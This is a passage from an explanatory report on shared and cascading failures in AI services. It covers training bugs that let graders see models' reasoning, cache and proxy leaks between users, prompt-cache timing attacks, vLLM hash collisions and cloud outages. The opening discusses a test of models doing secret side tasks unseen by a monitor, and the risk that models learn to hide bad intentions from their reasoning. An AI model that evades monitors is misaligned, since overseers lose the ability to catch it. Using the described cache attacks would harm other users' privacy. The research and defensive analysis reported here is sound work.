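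Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning. In one of its tests, a model must carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 can't separate the two explanations, because Opus 4.6 had the same error. When a fault affects several models in a row, the older ones become an unreliable baseline for judging the newer ones.

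A bug in shared training code can also make several safeguards on one model fail together. A developer may read a model's reasoning both in tests before release and in monitoring afterwards. A fault tree might treat these as two separate chances to catch a dangerous model and join them with an AND gate, but both would fail if training had taught the model to leave its bad intentions out of the text. Anthropic relied on written reasoning as evidence less than it might have because it has little confidence that any leading model fully reports its reasoning.

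*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that Anthropic could have found the error with little effort. Someone who knew what to look for could have read 100 random samples of the reward code's input. With reasoning in 8 percent of samples, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly have missed an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6, which exposed the reasoning in under 0.01 percent of samples, because 100 samples would have had at most about a 1 percent chance of including an exposed one. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the score changes.

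A fault of the same kind at OpenAI affected several models. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists them as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. A new automated system found the error in past training runs. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are difficult to measure.

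Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this analysis. The graders, which are language models that score attempts, gave similar rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and OpenAI's measure of how easily a monitor can read the models stayed fairly constant. The reviewer estimates that this evidence removes 80 percent of the concern. The remaining concern is that the tests would miss a rare effect. The faulty grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those and received a lower score each time, it could have learned to stop mentioning it without changing the averages OpenAI measured. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3 percent chance that training suppressed such statements.

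The failures within each company had a common cause. Neither company has reported sharing the faulty code with the other. More likely, both built large, complicated training systems in which this mistake is easy to make. Correcting one company's code would not have corrected the other's, so an analyst should count two faults but not treat them as unrelated.

### Faults that outlast the repair

Buying the same model from a second supplier protects less against training faults than against serving faults. Bedrock customers mostly avoided the 2025 routing bug, but a fault in Claude's weights would have reached them in full. The useful backup for training faults is a model from a different training process.

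The effect can also pass from one model to the next, because developers often train a new model partly on text that older models wrote. Anthropic did this early in the training of Mythos Preview, using transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had themselves learned from earlier ones. The oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood's reviewer notes that OpenAI also sometimes trains on earlier models' outputs, and worries that this makes flaws hard to remove from later models.

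Such a chain is a cascade that begins with a common-cause failure. Faulty code affects several models at once, and each can then pass the effect to its successors, even after the developer corrects the code. OpenAI reports that the grading error did not affect GPT-5.5, the next model in its series. GPT-5.5 could still have inherited the effect if the company trained it on outputs from the affected models. To check, a developer would need a record of which models wrote each part of the training data and which software version ran the training.

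## How does a caching bug show one user another user's data?

A caching bug can show one user another user's data by returning a stored result to the wrong request. A cache keeps each result under a key, a label that a program uses to find it again, and it is safe only if no user's request can match a key that belongs to someone else. The same error can occur in a connection pool. Opening a connection between two programs takes time, so a busy server opens several in advance, lends one to each request and takes it back afterwards. Each reply must go only to the request that asked for it, and the connection must hold no leftover data when another request borrows it. If the cache or the pool fails to meet these conditions, one user receives data belonging to another, which is called session mixing.

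### The ChatGPT incident of 20 March 2023

ChatGPT's servers cached user information in Redis, a program that holds data in memory for fast access. They reached Redis through a pool of connections managed by redis-py, an open-source library. OpenAI later explained that each connection worked like two queues, one for requests and one for replies. Only its position in the queue linked a reply to its request.

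The bug appeared when a server canceled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply. Suppose this happened to user A's request, and user B's request used the same connection next.

| Step | Event | Replies waiting on the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The server sends A's request to Redis | none |
| 2 | The server cancels A's request, but Redis answers it anyway | A's data |
| 3 | The connection returns to the pool | A's data |
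| 4 | The server sends B's request on the same connection | A's data, then B's data |
| 5 | The server collects the first reply and gives it to B | B's data |

B now has A's data, and B's own reply is left unread on the connection. If the connection stays in use, each later user gets the data meant for the user before them.

In most cases, B saw an error message instead. If B had asked for a list of conversations and the waiting reply held account details, the program could not use it, and B had to try again. The leftover data reached the screen only when it happened to be the type B's request expected. The program checked the data's format but not its owner, so it was only by luck that it usually blocked another user's data.

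The bug probably had little effect while servers rarely canceled requests at the wrong moment. Then, at 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI accidentally caused a spike in cancellations with a server change. Each connection now had a small chance of returning the wrong data, and because ChatGPT had so many users, some of them saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and perhaps the first message of a stranger's new conversation. OpenAI took the service offline that day.

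The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. The details were names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiration dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. Another subscriber would have seen them only by opening a confirmation email that went to the wrong person or by visiting the subscription management page during those hours. OpenAI therefore believes that very few people's details reached a stranger. It also said that some emails might have gone to the wrong person before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any.

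The bug was only in the redis-py client that works with both Redis Cluster (Redis spread over several machines) and Asyncio, Python's system for handling many tasks at once. Any other company using that client had the same defect, but might never have noticed it if its servers seldom canceled requests. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch, which fixed the bug for everyone who then upgraded. OpenAI also added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This check would catch a different bug with the same effect, because it doesn't depend on the order of the queues.

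### Responses that reached the next customer

Session mixing can also happen without a cache. Customers who used Claude through Google's Vertex AI largely avoided the routing bug that worsened the model's answers in September 2025. But according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), Google discovered on 23 September that Vertex AI had sent a limited number of responses to the wrong recipients.

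The cause was in Google's proxies, programs that pass traffic between customers and models. A program sending a long request can first check whether the server will accept it, and the server sends a "continue" message before its real response. Some proxies mishandled these requests and sent the response to one request as the response to the next on the same connection. Google has not described the mistake in more detail, but a proxy that treated the "continue" message as the full response would behave this way, because the real response would still be waiting when the next request arrived.

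The fault affected streaming requests, in which the reply appears piece by piece, to models from at least seven developers: Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI (its freely downloadable models), Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and AI21. These models have different weights and training, but their answers passed through the same proxies. A company that used Claude on Vertex AI with a Mistral model as backup would have been exposed through both. Google's own Gemini models were not affected and would have been a better backup. Google fixed the fault for Claude by 26 September and for the last of the others by 28 September.

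### How a serving engine reuses part of a prompt

Serving engines also have a key-value cache. As a model processes a prompt, it calculates numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them to predict the tokens that follow. In chat models, these numbers depend only on the token and the text before it. Two prompts that begin with the same text therefore have the same keys and values until they diverge, and reusing them is called prefix caching.

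Many requests start the same way because companies put standing instructions before the user's question. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* gives the example of a travel assistant whose every request opens with the same 30 tokens. Caching longer instructions saves enough computation to affect prices. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) notes that OpenAI charges 90 percent less for cached input tokens on its GPT-5 models. A cache that works correctly does not change the answers.

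To find matches between prompts, an engine such as vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of tokens and compares the blocks' hashes. It calculates each hash from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. A match on the third block therefore implies a match on the first two, unless two different texts happen to have the same hash. In that case, called a collision, the engine would continue one person's request from the numbers stored for a different text.

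### Prompts that collide on purpose

vLLM calculated its hashes with Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but does not resist deliberate collisions as a cryptographic hash does. The chain has to start from something, since the first block has no predecessor, and vLLM used a hash of Python's empty value, None. OSV's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) explains that this starting value became a predictable constant in Python 3.12. An attacker could then work out in advance which prompts would collide (CVE-2025-25183).

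Chance collisions are extremely rare. For a cache that holds 50,000 prompts of 300 tokens each, the vLLM developers expected one in every trillion requests. An engine with blocks of 16 tokens and hashes of 64 bits gives about the same result:

stored blocks = 50,000 × 300 ÷ 16 ≈ 940,000

chance per request ≈ 940,000 × (300 ÷ 16) ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1 in a trillion

Such an accident would happen about once in three years on a service with a billion requests a day, but an attacker could cause one deliberately. Someone who knows a commonly used prompt, such as the published instructions of a popular chatbot, could look for another prompt with the same hash and send it first. The engine would store the keys and values computed from the attacker's prompt, then reuse them for other people's requests that begin with the genuine instructions. Those people would get answers based on the attacker's text.

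Because every vLLM server running Python 3.12 started its chain from the same constant, two prompts that collided on one server would also collide on others with the same model and settings, even if the servers had no contact with each other. This happened without any change to vLLM's code, because vLLM's protection had depended on a detail of Python that the Python developers changed for their own reasons.

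Version 0.7.2 of vLLM starts the hash chain from a new value each time the engine runs, so an attacker can no longer prepare a collision in advance. The developers acknowledged that a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would be safer, but it would take more time and memory. The official severity score is 2.6 out of 10, based on a small effect on the correctness of answers and none on confidentiality. In principle, an attacker might also learn something about a victim's earlier prompt by sending text that collides with it, because the model would continue from the victim's words, but the attacker would need to know a good deal about the prompt beforehand.

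### What response times reveal

Even a prefix cache without bugs can reveal information if customers share it. The first token arrives sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already cached, so a fast response suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt that began the same way. An attacker can guess another customer's text and use the response time to check the guess, without ever seeing the text.

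Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caches shared between accounts in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account, playing the attacker, sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent and a different ending, and measured the time to the first token. The researchers compared 250 of these times with 250 for new random prompts. The chance that two random prompts share even their first 15 letters is below one in 10²⁵, so a new prompt would almost certainly match nothing in the cache. The researchers reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred million tests.

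They detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, a customer could get a faster response because of a prompt sent by a customer in a different organization:

| Cache shared among all customers | Cache shared only within an organization |
|---|---|
| Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI (text-embedding-3-small), Perplexity, Replicate | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |

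OpenAI appears twice because it treated its chat model differently from its embedding model, which turns text into numbers for use in search. From the embedding model's speed, the researchers could also infer that it reads each token without looking ahead, since reusing the beginning of a text works only in models that do so. OpenAI had not made this public. The nine providers without detected caching may still have had some, since the test covered only one or two cheap models from each.

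The audit proves that customers shared caches but not that anyone stole a prompt. An attacker has to guess the victim's text, and prefix matching makes that easier because the attacker can often guess a prompt in stages. In NVIDIA's example, the victim asks for help planning a vacation in Orlando in August. With 500 plausible cities and 12 months there are 6,000 combinations, but an attacker who finds the city first needs at most 512 guesses. An engine that matches only whole blocks removes this advantage when the city and the month fall in the same block. Longer secrets with no pattern, such as passwords, are much harder to guess.

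Network delays, batching and calls to outside tools also make individual response times hard to interpret. In the audit, how accurately response times separated cached prompts from new ones varied widely, and the accuracy was close to perfect only at Replicate. An attacker can't repeat a guess to average out the noise, because the first attempt puts the attacker's own text in the cache. The researchers could avoid this problem by making a new random prompt for each measurement.

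Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. They know of at least five that made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations.

### When a gateway makes many customers look like one

Separating caches by organization protects people only if the provider can tell which organization each request comes from. OpenRouter, a gateway that gives its users access to many providers' models through a single account, normally forwards requests with its own credentials. A provider therefore treats all of OpenRouter's users as one organization and may let them share a cache.

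Fahey tested this between 12 November and 8 December 2025 with one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. When two accounts used a provider directly, neither benefited from the other's prompts. When the accounts went through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached tokens for every one of the second account's requests, and response times at Fireworks clearly showed sharing. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, because only 4.8 percent of the requests had cached tokens, far below the study's 50 percent threshold for detecting sharing this way. Those cached tokens still suggest some sharing, since the prompts were random and nobody else would have sent them.

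When OpenRouter users supplied their own credentials for a provider, the sharing disappeared at all three providers. This shows that the shared credentials caused it, not the gateway's routing. The study covered only three models, but the same thing could happen on any gateway that forwards many customers' requests with the same credentials, including one that a company runs for its own departments. Each provider had separated its customers as promised, and OpenRouter had only forwarded requests, so a security review of either a provider or OpenRouter alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

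OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but had not responded to the invitation by the time of publication.

### Apparent leaks in June 2026 and July 2025

On 5 June 2026, several developers wrote on X that Claude's API had sent them answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic had an outage that day which, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026), lasted from 15:08 to 18:27 UTC and affected four versions of Claude Opus and one of Sonnet. The status updates, which Pingoru's *Elevated errors on many Claude models* (2026) copied as they appeared, mention a lower rate of successful requests but not any exposure of data.

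The evidence for a leak consists of users' posts and screenshots. 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a screenshot in which the user's conversation had been replaced by an unrelated article about sport in Colombia. Some developers said they had ruled out errors in their own code. In *AI API security* (2026), cside, which sells browser-monitoring software, considers the reports consistent with session mixing and compares them with the ChatGPT incident. The company chose not to publish the screenshots in case they contained another customer's data. This was responsible, but it means readers cannot examine them.

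Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the claim in any of these accounts. TechRound (2026) reports that the company was investigating it but quotes no statement, and cside's article still described the leak as unconfirmed after an update on 5 August. The unproven reports coincided with an outage, which fits either explanation, because a system under strain may mix up its connections or give a model a damaged prompt.

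A damaged prompt explains a similar scare from the previous year. In May 2025, a security researcher writing as requilence (2025) was using an OpenAI model to transcribe audio files close to the 1,500-second limit. The model returned coherent text on unrelated subjects in several languages instead of transcripts, including a financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan. The researcher asked ChatGPT, without web access, for a report on the same company, and it said it had no such data. This seemed to prove that the analysis had come from another person's session.

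The researcher reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 May, received only an automatic reply, and published a warning on 15 July. The next day OpenAI's security team explained that the software had cut audio over a certain limit down to nothing, so the model had received an empty prompt, picked a first token at random and continued from there. OpenAI had already fixed the bug.

OpenAI's statement is the only direct account of the mechanism available to outsiders, but the text itself supports it. The researcher rechecked the Kazakh company's accounts and found that most of the figures were round numbers, such as 17,000,000, and did not match public records. The test with ChatGPT had been misleading because a model that refuses to invent figures when asked may still invent them when it receives no request. The researcher withdrew the claim and apologized.

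These cases show that fluent text on a strange subject is poor evidence of a leak. Facts the model couldn't have known would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the person they concerned confirmed sending them. Users could also run a test like the one Gu and colleagues designed, in which one account sends prompts containing long random strings while another watches for them. A string of 15 random letters appearing in the second account's responses would be almost conclusive. But a fault that lasts three hours may end before anyone sets up the test, and the provider's logs would then be the best evidence.

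### Defenses and what they cost

The protection against session mixing that takes the least computation is to label each piece of data with its owner and compare the label with the person asking, as OpenAI now does with its Redis cache. This adds one comparison per lookup, but it can't catch errors that happen after the check. A check on cached data would not have helped Google's customers, because the proxies misdirected the responses after the models had produced them. A customer's program could catch such errors by attaching a random number to each request, having the service return the number inside the response, and discarding any response with the wrong number. This would cover every shared component between the program and the service, including components the customer doesn't know about.

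Connections need a different rule, which is to close any connection whose request ended early instead of returning it to the pool. Opening a replacement takes a few extra exchanges between the machines, which hardly matters when cancellations are rare. But cancellations rise when a service is overloaded, and the new connections then add to the load. In a system with too little capacity, preventing the leak this way could cause cascading failures. OpenAI enlarged its Redis cluster after the incident to make connection errors less likely at extreme load.

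The hardest choice concerns prefix caching, where safety and speed conflict. A provider can separate customers completely by mixing a secret value, called a salt, into the first hash of each customer's chain. Identical prompts from two customers then have different hashes and never match. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) tests a version that puts a different token at the start of each user's prompts. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that turning off sharing between users works but removes most of the cache's benefit.

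Suppose a thousand users each send a 150-token question to an assistant with 2,000 tokens of instructions. With a shared cache, the engine processes the instructions once and each question separately, for a total of 152,000 tokens. If every user has a separate cache, it processes the instructions a thousand times, for a total of 2,150,000 tokens, about 14 times as many.

*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) proposes adding the salt only where prompts begin to differ. In the example, all users would still share the instructions, each question would have a private chain, and the engine would again read about 152,000 tokens. Addagada estimates that this keeps 93 percent of the benefit, but supports the estimate with a simulation of 1,000 trials, not data from a live service. The actual percentage would depend on how much of each prompt is the same for all users. Developers can get a similar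 effect without changing the engine by putting a random session number after the instructions and before anything personal, as NVIDIA recommends.

Under this compromise, an attacker could still guess the instructions. Addagada assumes that identifying information appears only after the prompts diverge, but a company may regard its instructions as a trade secret, and Fahey lists stealing them among the likely uses of a shared cache. A provider could keep each company's instructions in a separate cache shared only among that company's users, but it would then store common text more than once.

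Another design, CachePrune, lets customers share the parts of prompts that an automatic detector classifies as harmless, but the detector can miss a name or an account number. *CacheSolidarity* isolates the beginnings of prompts according to how users share them, without judging their content. Neither approach helps if the provider misidentifies its users. Fahey suggests that gateways send a separate identifier for each user and that providers divide their caches by it. OpenAI already accepts a label that influences which cache server receives a request, but requests from two users with different labels can still reach the same server.

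Separating caches would not have prevented the Claude Code bug that repeatedly cleared a user's own reasoning, because the bug stayed within a single session.

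## How often do AI services fail together?

Services run by one company often have outages on the same day. In public records up to August 2024, outages at rival companies coincided about as often as chance would predict. Since then, faults at network and cloud suppliers have taken rivals offline together. Researchers know much less about shared faults that make answers worse without stopping a service, because these rarely appear in outage records.

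### How many packages depend on PyTorch

The number of projects that use a piece of software limits how far a flaw in it can spread. Gao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI*, measured this for PyTorch and for TensorFlow, Google's rival framework. For each framework, they searched the records of all 354,636 packages on PyPI in November 2021 for those that listed it as a dependency, then for packages that depended on those, and so on until they found no more. The PyTorch network had 3,278 packages and the TensorFlow network had 2,567.

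Some packages in the network are themselves widely shared. In 2021, 943 packages depended on torchvision, which supplies data and models for image recognition. A bad torchvision release could therefore have reached more than a quarter of the PyTorch network without any change to PyTorch.

A particular flaw would affect fewer packages than these counts suggest. In a sample that Gao and colleagues checked, 98.8 percent of packages in the PyTorch network imported the dependencies they listed, but a program can import PyTorch and never call the faulty function. Some packages also require versions that lack the flaw. However, the counts omit private company software and projects never published on PyPI, and they predate vLLM.

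A developer may not know about a shared dependency that is many steps away. *PyPitfall* (2025) describes a package with 117 dependencies in a chain 23 levels deep, the longest its search found. It also found packages whose dependency rules encode a Sudoku puzzle, so a raw count of dependency links on PyPI includes some that nobody needs.

Flaws in shared packages can also stay hidden for a long time. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) cites earlier research on PyPI in which maintainers fixed about 41 percent of flaws only after public disclosure. In those cases, attackers could read about the flaw before a fix existed, and every project with the flawed version was exposed at once.

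Some of this software can be reached directly from the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, for a year and found 152,137 internet addresses where strangers could connect to it. The number of machines was probably smaller, because addresses came and went quickly and one machine can have several in a year, but the mix of software versions was stable. The study concludes that safer default settings from Ollama's developers and warnings from cloud companies would help more than contacting owners one by one.

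### Outages on the same day

Dependency counts show only how many systems could fail together. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) studied actual outages of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. They collected every outage listed on the companies' status pages up to 31 August 2024 and, for each pair of services, counted the days on which both had an outage.

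When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80 percent of the time. About 72 percent of Anthropic's incident reports listed all three services, while only 8 percent of OpenAI's listed all four of its services. Chu and colleagues suggest that Anthropic isolates its services poorly. The status pages can't show whether a single fault hit all three services or whether one service, such as the API, made the others fail.

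The results look very different across companies. Claude and Character.AI each had outages on 29 days. ChatGPT had outages on 11.15 percent of all days, so by chance alone, both ChatGPT and Claude would have outages on about 3.2 days (29 × 0.1115). The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other pairs.

| Services | Days with outages at both | Days expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
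| ChatGPT and Claude | 7 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI API and Claude | 3 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT and Character.AI | 1 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI API and Character.AI | 2 | 2.1 |
| Claude and Character.AI | 0 | 2.0 |

The five pairs had 13 such days in total, almost exactly the expected number. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between companies and concluded that customers could use one company's service as a backup for another's.

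ChatGPT and Claude had outages on the same day seven times, about twice the 3.2 expected if their outages were independent. Seven or more shared days would happen by chance about 4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of a link, because with five pairs to compare, one will often stand out by accident. Part of the excess also arises because both companies had more incidents on weekdays. If all their outages had fallen on weekdays, the expected number would be about 4.5.

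Two outages on the same day may not overlap. ChatGPT's and Claude's incidents took a little over three hours to resolve on average, and two three-hour outages at random times on one day overlap about a quarter of the time. Even if customers had been left with neither service on every day that both had an outage, Claude would have been a useful backup, because ChatGPT had an outage on about one day in nine, while both had one on only 7 of the 418 days in Claude's record, or about one in sixty.

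Claude and Character.AI had no failures on the same day, although both companies use Google's cloud. Chance alone would produce two such days on average and none about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence on whether sharing a cloud matters.

A more basic weakness of status pages is that companies decide what to put on them. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this bias, though they cite earlier work suggesting that companies can't easily hide failures that many users notice. Averages can also hide smaller failures. OpenAI says its availability figures combine all subscription levels, models and error types. If a model that handles 2 percent of requests failed for a whole day, the combined figure for that day could still be 98 percent. Anthropic's three bugs of 2025 degraded some answers for weeks before the company confirmed them, and a count of outages would have missed that period.

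Status pages also seldom explain what went wrong. Only about 6 percent of the incident reports in the study came with a postmortem, so an analyst usually can't tell whether two simultaneous outages had the same cause.

### Later records

The same research group then built a tool that keeps collecting these reports. In *FAILS*, Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) used it to gather 792 reports on 11 services from four companies up to January 2025. They again found that Anthropic's failures most often hit all its services and that OpenAI's tended to hit one. They counted simultaneous failures only within each company, so the results don't show whether different companies' services fail together.

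*AIDA* (2026) covers 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Removing duplicates reduces its 8,189 raw reports to 5,868 incidents, and Anthropic's 1,529 reports to 727 incidents. Counting every report as a separate failure would roughly double Anthropic's apparent failure rate and create many false coincidences, because duplicate reports of one outage would look like simultaneous failures. Primary sources confirmed only about half of the incidents.

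The registry also makes it possible to estimate how much overlap independent failures would produce. For incidents that lasted between an hour and a day, it records 838 hours of disruption for developers who use Anthropic's services and 887 hours for those who use OpenAI's. The 22 months contain about 16,000 hours:

expected overlap = 838 × 887 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 46 hours

A customer with accounts at both companies should expect both to have problems at the same time for roughly 46 hours, even if the companies share nothing. An overlap well above that would suggest a link, although busy weekdays would explain some of the excess here too.

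User complaints provide a check that doesn't depend on the companies. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) summarizes a report by Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days of major disruption in early 2026, which the summary attributes to rapid growth. That suggests problems specific to one company more than causes shared with its rivals. But the summary also attributes a significant part of AI downtime to cloud suppliers. A fault at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 complaints in the United States, though many were probably about services unrelated to AI.

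### The Cloudflare failure of November 2025

The clearest case of rival AI services failing together came on 18 November 2025, when Cloudflare's network failed. Cloudflare relays and protects traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, and visitors to those sites saw an error page. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists ChatGPT and OpenAI's video generator Sora among the affected services and says Claude reportedly had problems too. Nothing suggests the models themselves had stopped working.

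Cloudflare (2025) describes the cause in detail. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses. Cloudflare sends a new copy of the file to its whole network every few minutes. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The query that built the file did not specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it also returned duplicate rows.

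The file normally listed about 60 features, and the program that read it had room for 200. The duplicates took it over the limit, so the program crashed and requests that depended on it failed. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, reports that a significant percentage of the services that use Cloudflare returned errors within minutes.

Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, which normally limits the damage from a mistake. It didn't help here because every new file went to the whole network, whichever part of the database had produced it. At first the network repeatedly failed and recovered, depending on whether the latest file came from an updated part.

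This pattern made engineers suspect an attack, as did the failure of Cloudflare's status page at about the same time. The page runs entirely on another company's systems, and its failure turned out to be a coincidence. Simultaneous failures can therefore mislead even engineers who have full access to their own records.

The bad file made the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software return errors. The older version kept running and reported no errors, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked many real people. Customers on the older version who did not use the score noticed nothing.

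Engineers put back an older file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The recovery then slowed Cloudflare's control panel until about 15:30, because people who had been unable to log in all tried again and created a backlog. Everything was working by 17:06.

A business that used ChatGPT and kept Claude as a backup could have lost both that day, though the two have separate models and serving software. The common cause was in the network in front of them, which a fault tree that began at the serving engine would leave out. Notebookcheck (2026), a technology site, makes a similar point for consumers who pay for two chatbots, and recommends that they also keep a smaller model on their own device, which gives worse answers but works offline.

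### A healthy cluster that failed after the first

ChatGPT's outage of 10 April 2024 cascaded from one cluster, or large group of servers, to another. Each cluster has a control plane, software that tracks the servers and directs their work. According to OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2024), one cluster's control plane ran out of memory and several services failed. Staff moved traffic to a healthy cluster and enlarged it to handle the extra work. But each added unit of software sent its own requests to that cluster's control plane, and the second cluster failed too.

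The second cluster would probably have kept working if nobody had moved the traffic. But both clusters' control planes could be overwhelmed in a similar way. OpenAI ended the outage by giving the control plane more memory and rebalancing the traffic. It also reduced the number of requests its services send to the control plane.

Chu and colleagues studied the same incident and found that OpenAI needed 2.7 hours to identify the problem, compared with an average of 0.65 hours for ChatGPT. The repair then took ten minutes. Complaints on Downdetector began to rise around half an hour before the start time in OpenAI's report, so even a carefully documented outage can last longer than the official record shows.

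A cascade can also spread from one company to another. Suppose a chatbot that handles ten million requests an hour goes down, and a fifth of its users switch to a rival that normally handles two million. The rival's load doubles within minutes. Programs that switch providers automatically can make this worse if they keep repeating failed requests. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes such retry storms in software that doesn't limit retries when it switches providers.

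Some of the seven days with outages at both ChatGPT and Claude may have happened this way. Daily counts can't distinguish between the possible causes, but exact times would help. A fault in a shared supplier should affect both services at nearly the same time, whereas in a cascade the second service fails only after traffic has moved to it.

### Bugs in serving engines

Public issue trackers, where people report problems with open-source software, contain more about causes than status pages do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied five engines (Llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM). They took a random sample of each engine's resolved bug reports up to December 2024, removed those that weren't bugs in the engine, and classified the remaining 929 by hand. A few bugs had more than one symptom, so the total below is slightly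 higher than 929.

| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 122 | 13% |
| One feature fails | 107 | 11% |
| Unusual speed or memory use | 53 | 6% |
| Engine hangs | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% |

Many of the crashes would never have affected a chatbot's users. The engine crashed during setup in 132 cases and during conversion of a model to its format in 108 more. Of the 664 bugs that appeared while the engine was running a model, 55 percent were crashes and 18 percent produced unexpected output.

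The "silent error" category is narrower than its name suggests. It covers internal faults that the engine failed to detect, and eight of the twelve occurred during conversion, when the engine wrote a damaged model file without any warning. Most wrong answers fall under unexpected output instead. In 102 of those cases the engine produced wrong text, and users could usually see that it was wrong:

| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
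|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
| Different text in different settings, with randomness off | 17 |
| Much too short or too long | 15 |
| Repetition | 13 |

The 17 cases of inconsistent text are most like Anthropic's compiler bug, because someone who saw only one version might find nothing wrong with it. These and the 12 silent errors make up about 3 percent of the sample. The true share is almost certainly higher, since people report only the bugs they notice and Liu and colleagues left out reports that were still open.

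The most common causes were faults in the engine's own functions (41 percent), problems with the environment it runs in (29 percent) and configuration (23 percent). Some of these come from software that other programs also use. Liu and colleagues attribute 98 cases to changes between versions of other software and 65 to missing or faulty dependencies, together about 15 percent of all the causes they recorded. An update to a shared library can therefore break several engines at once, but they did not count how often this happened.

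Liu and colleagues also found that patterns of symptoms and causes were similar in all five engines, with correlations above 0.5. Engines can have similar types of bugs without sharing any individual bug. The similarity is useful for testing, because a type of test that finds bugs in one engine will probably find some in another. To learn how often engines fail together, researchers would have to match individual bugs across engines and check whether the same input triggers them.

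*Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarizes an analysis of Transformers and vLLM that attributed about 40 percent of bugs to misuse of programming interfaces, the agreed ways for one piece of code to call another. Liu and colleagues attributed only 75 cases, or 7 percent of their causes, to such misuse. The gap probably reflects the choice of software and categories more than any change in the bugs. The analysis of Transformers and vLLM also found that most bugs got past the existing tests, often because no test covered the situation.

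*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people who run open-source models themselves. It traced most of the difficulty to the software environment, settings and deployment, and little to flaws in the models. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used Microsoft's internal incident records and likewise found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in its language-model services. Public trackers contain many setup problems that a large provider would fix before launch. Microsoft's records cover only one company, and outsiders can't check them.

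### Comparing providers of the same model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can offer the same model to customers. If they all run it correctly, their answers should follow the same probabilities. Researchers can test this from outside the companies, which might reveal silent faults that no status page lists.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of results could come from the same source. Suppose an auditor sends "Ibuprofen can" a thousand times to a correct copy of a model and a thousand times to a provider. The correct copy continues with "raise" 460 times and the provider's copy does so 400 times. If both used the same probabilities, a gap that large would appear less than once in a hundred tries, so the auditor would suspect that the provider runs the model differently. The study compared several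 such tests on a million answers from five models, including answers from commercial providers and from quantized versions, whose weights have been rounded to save memory.

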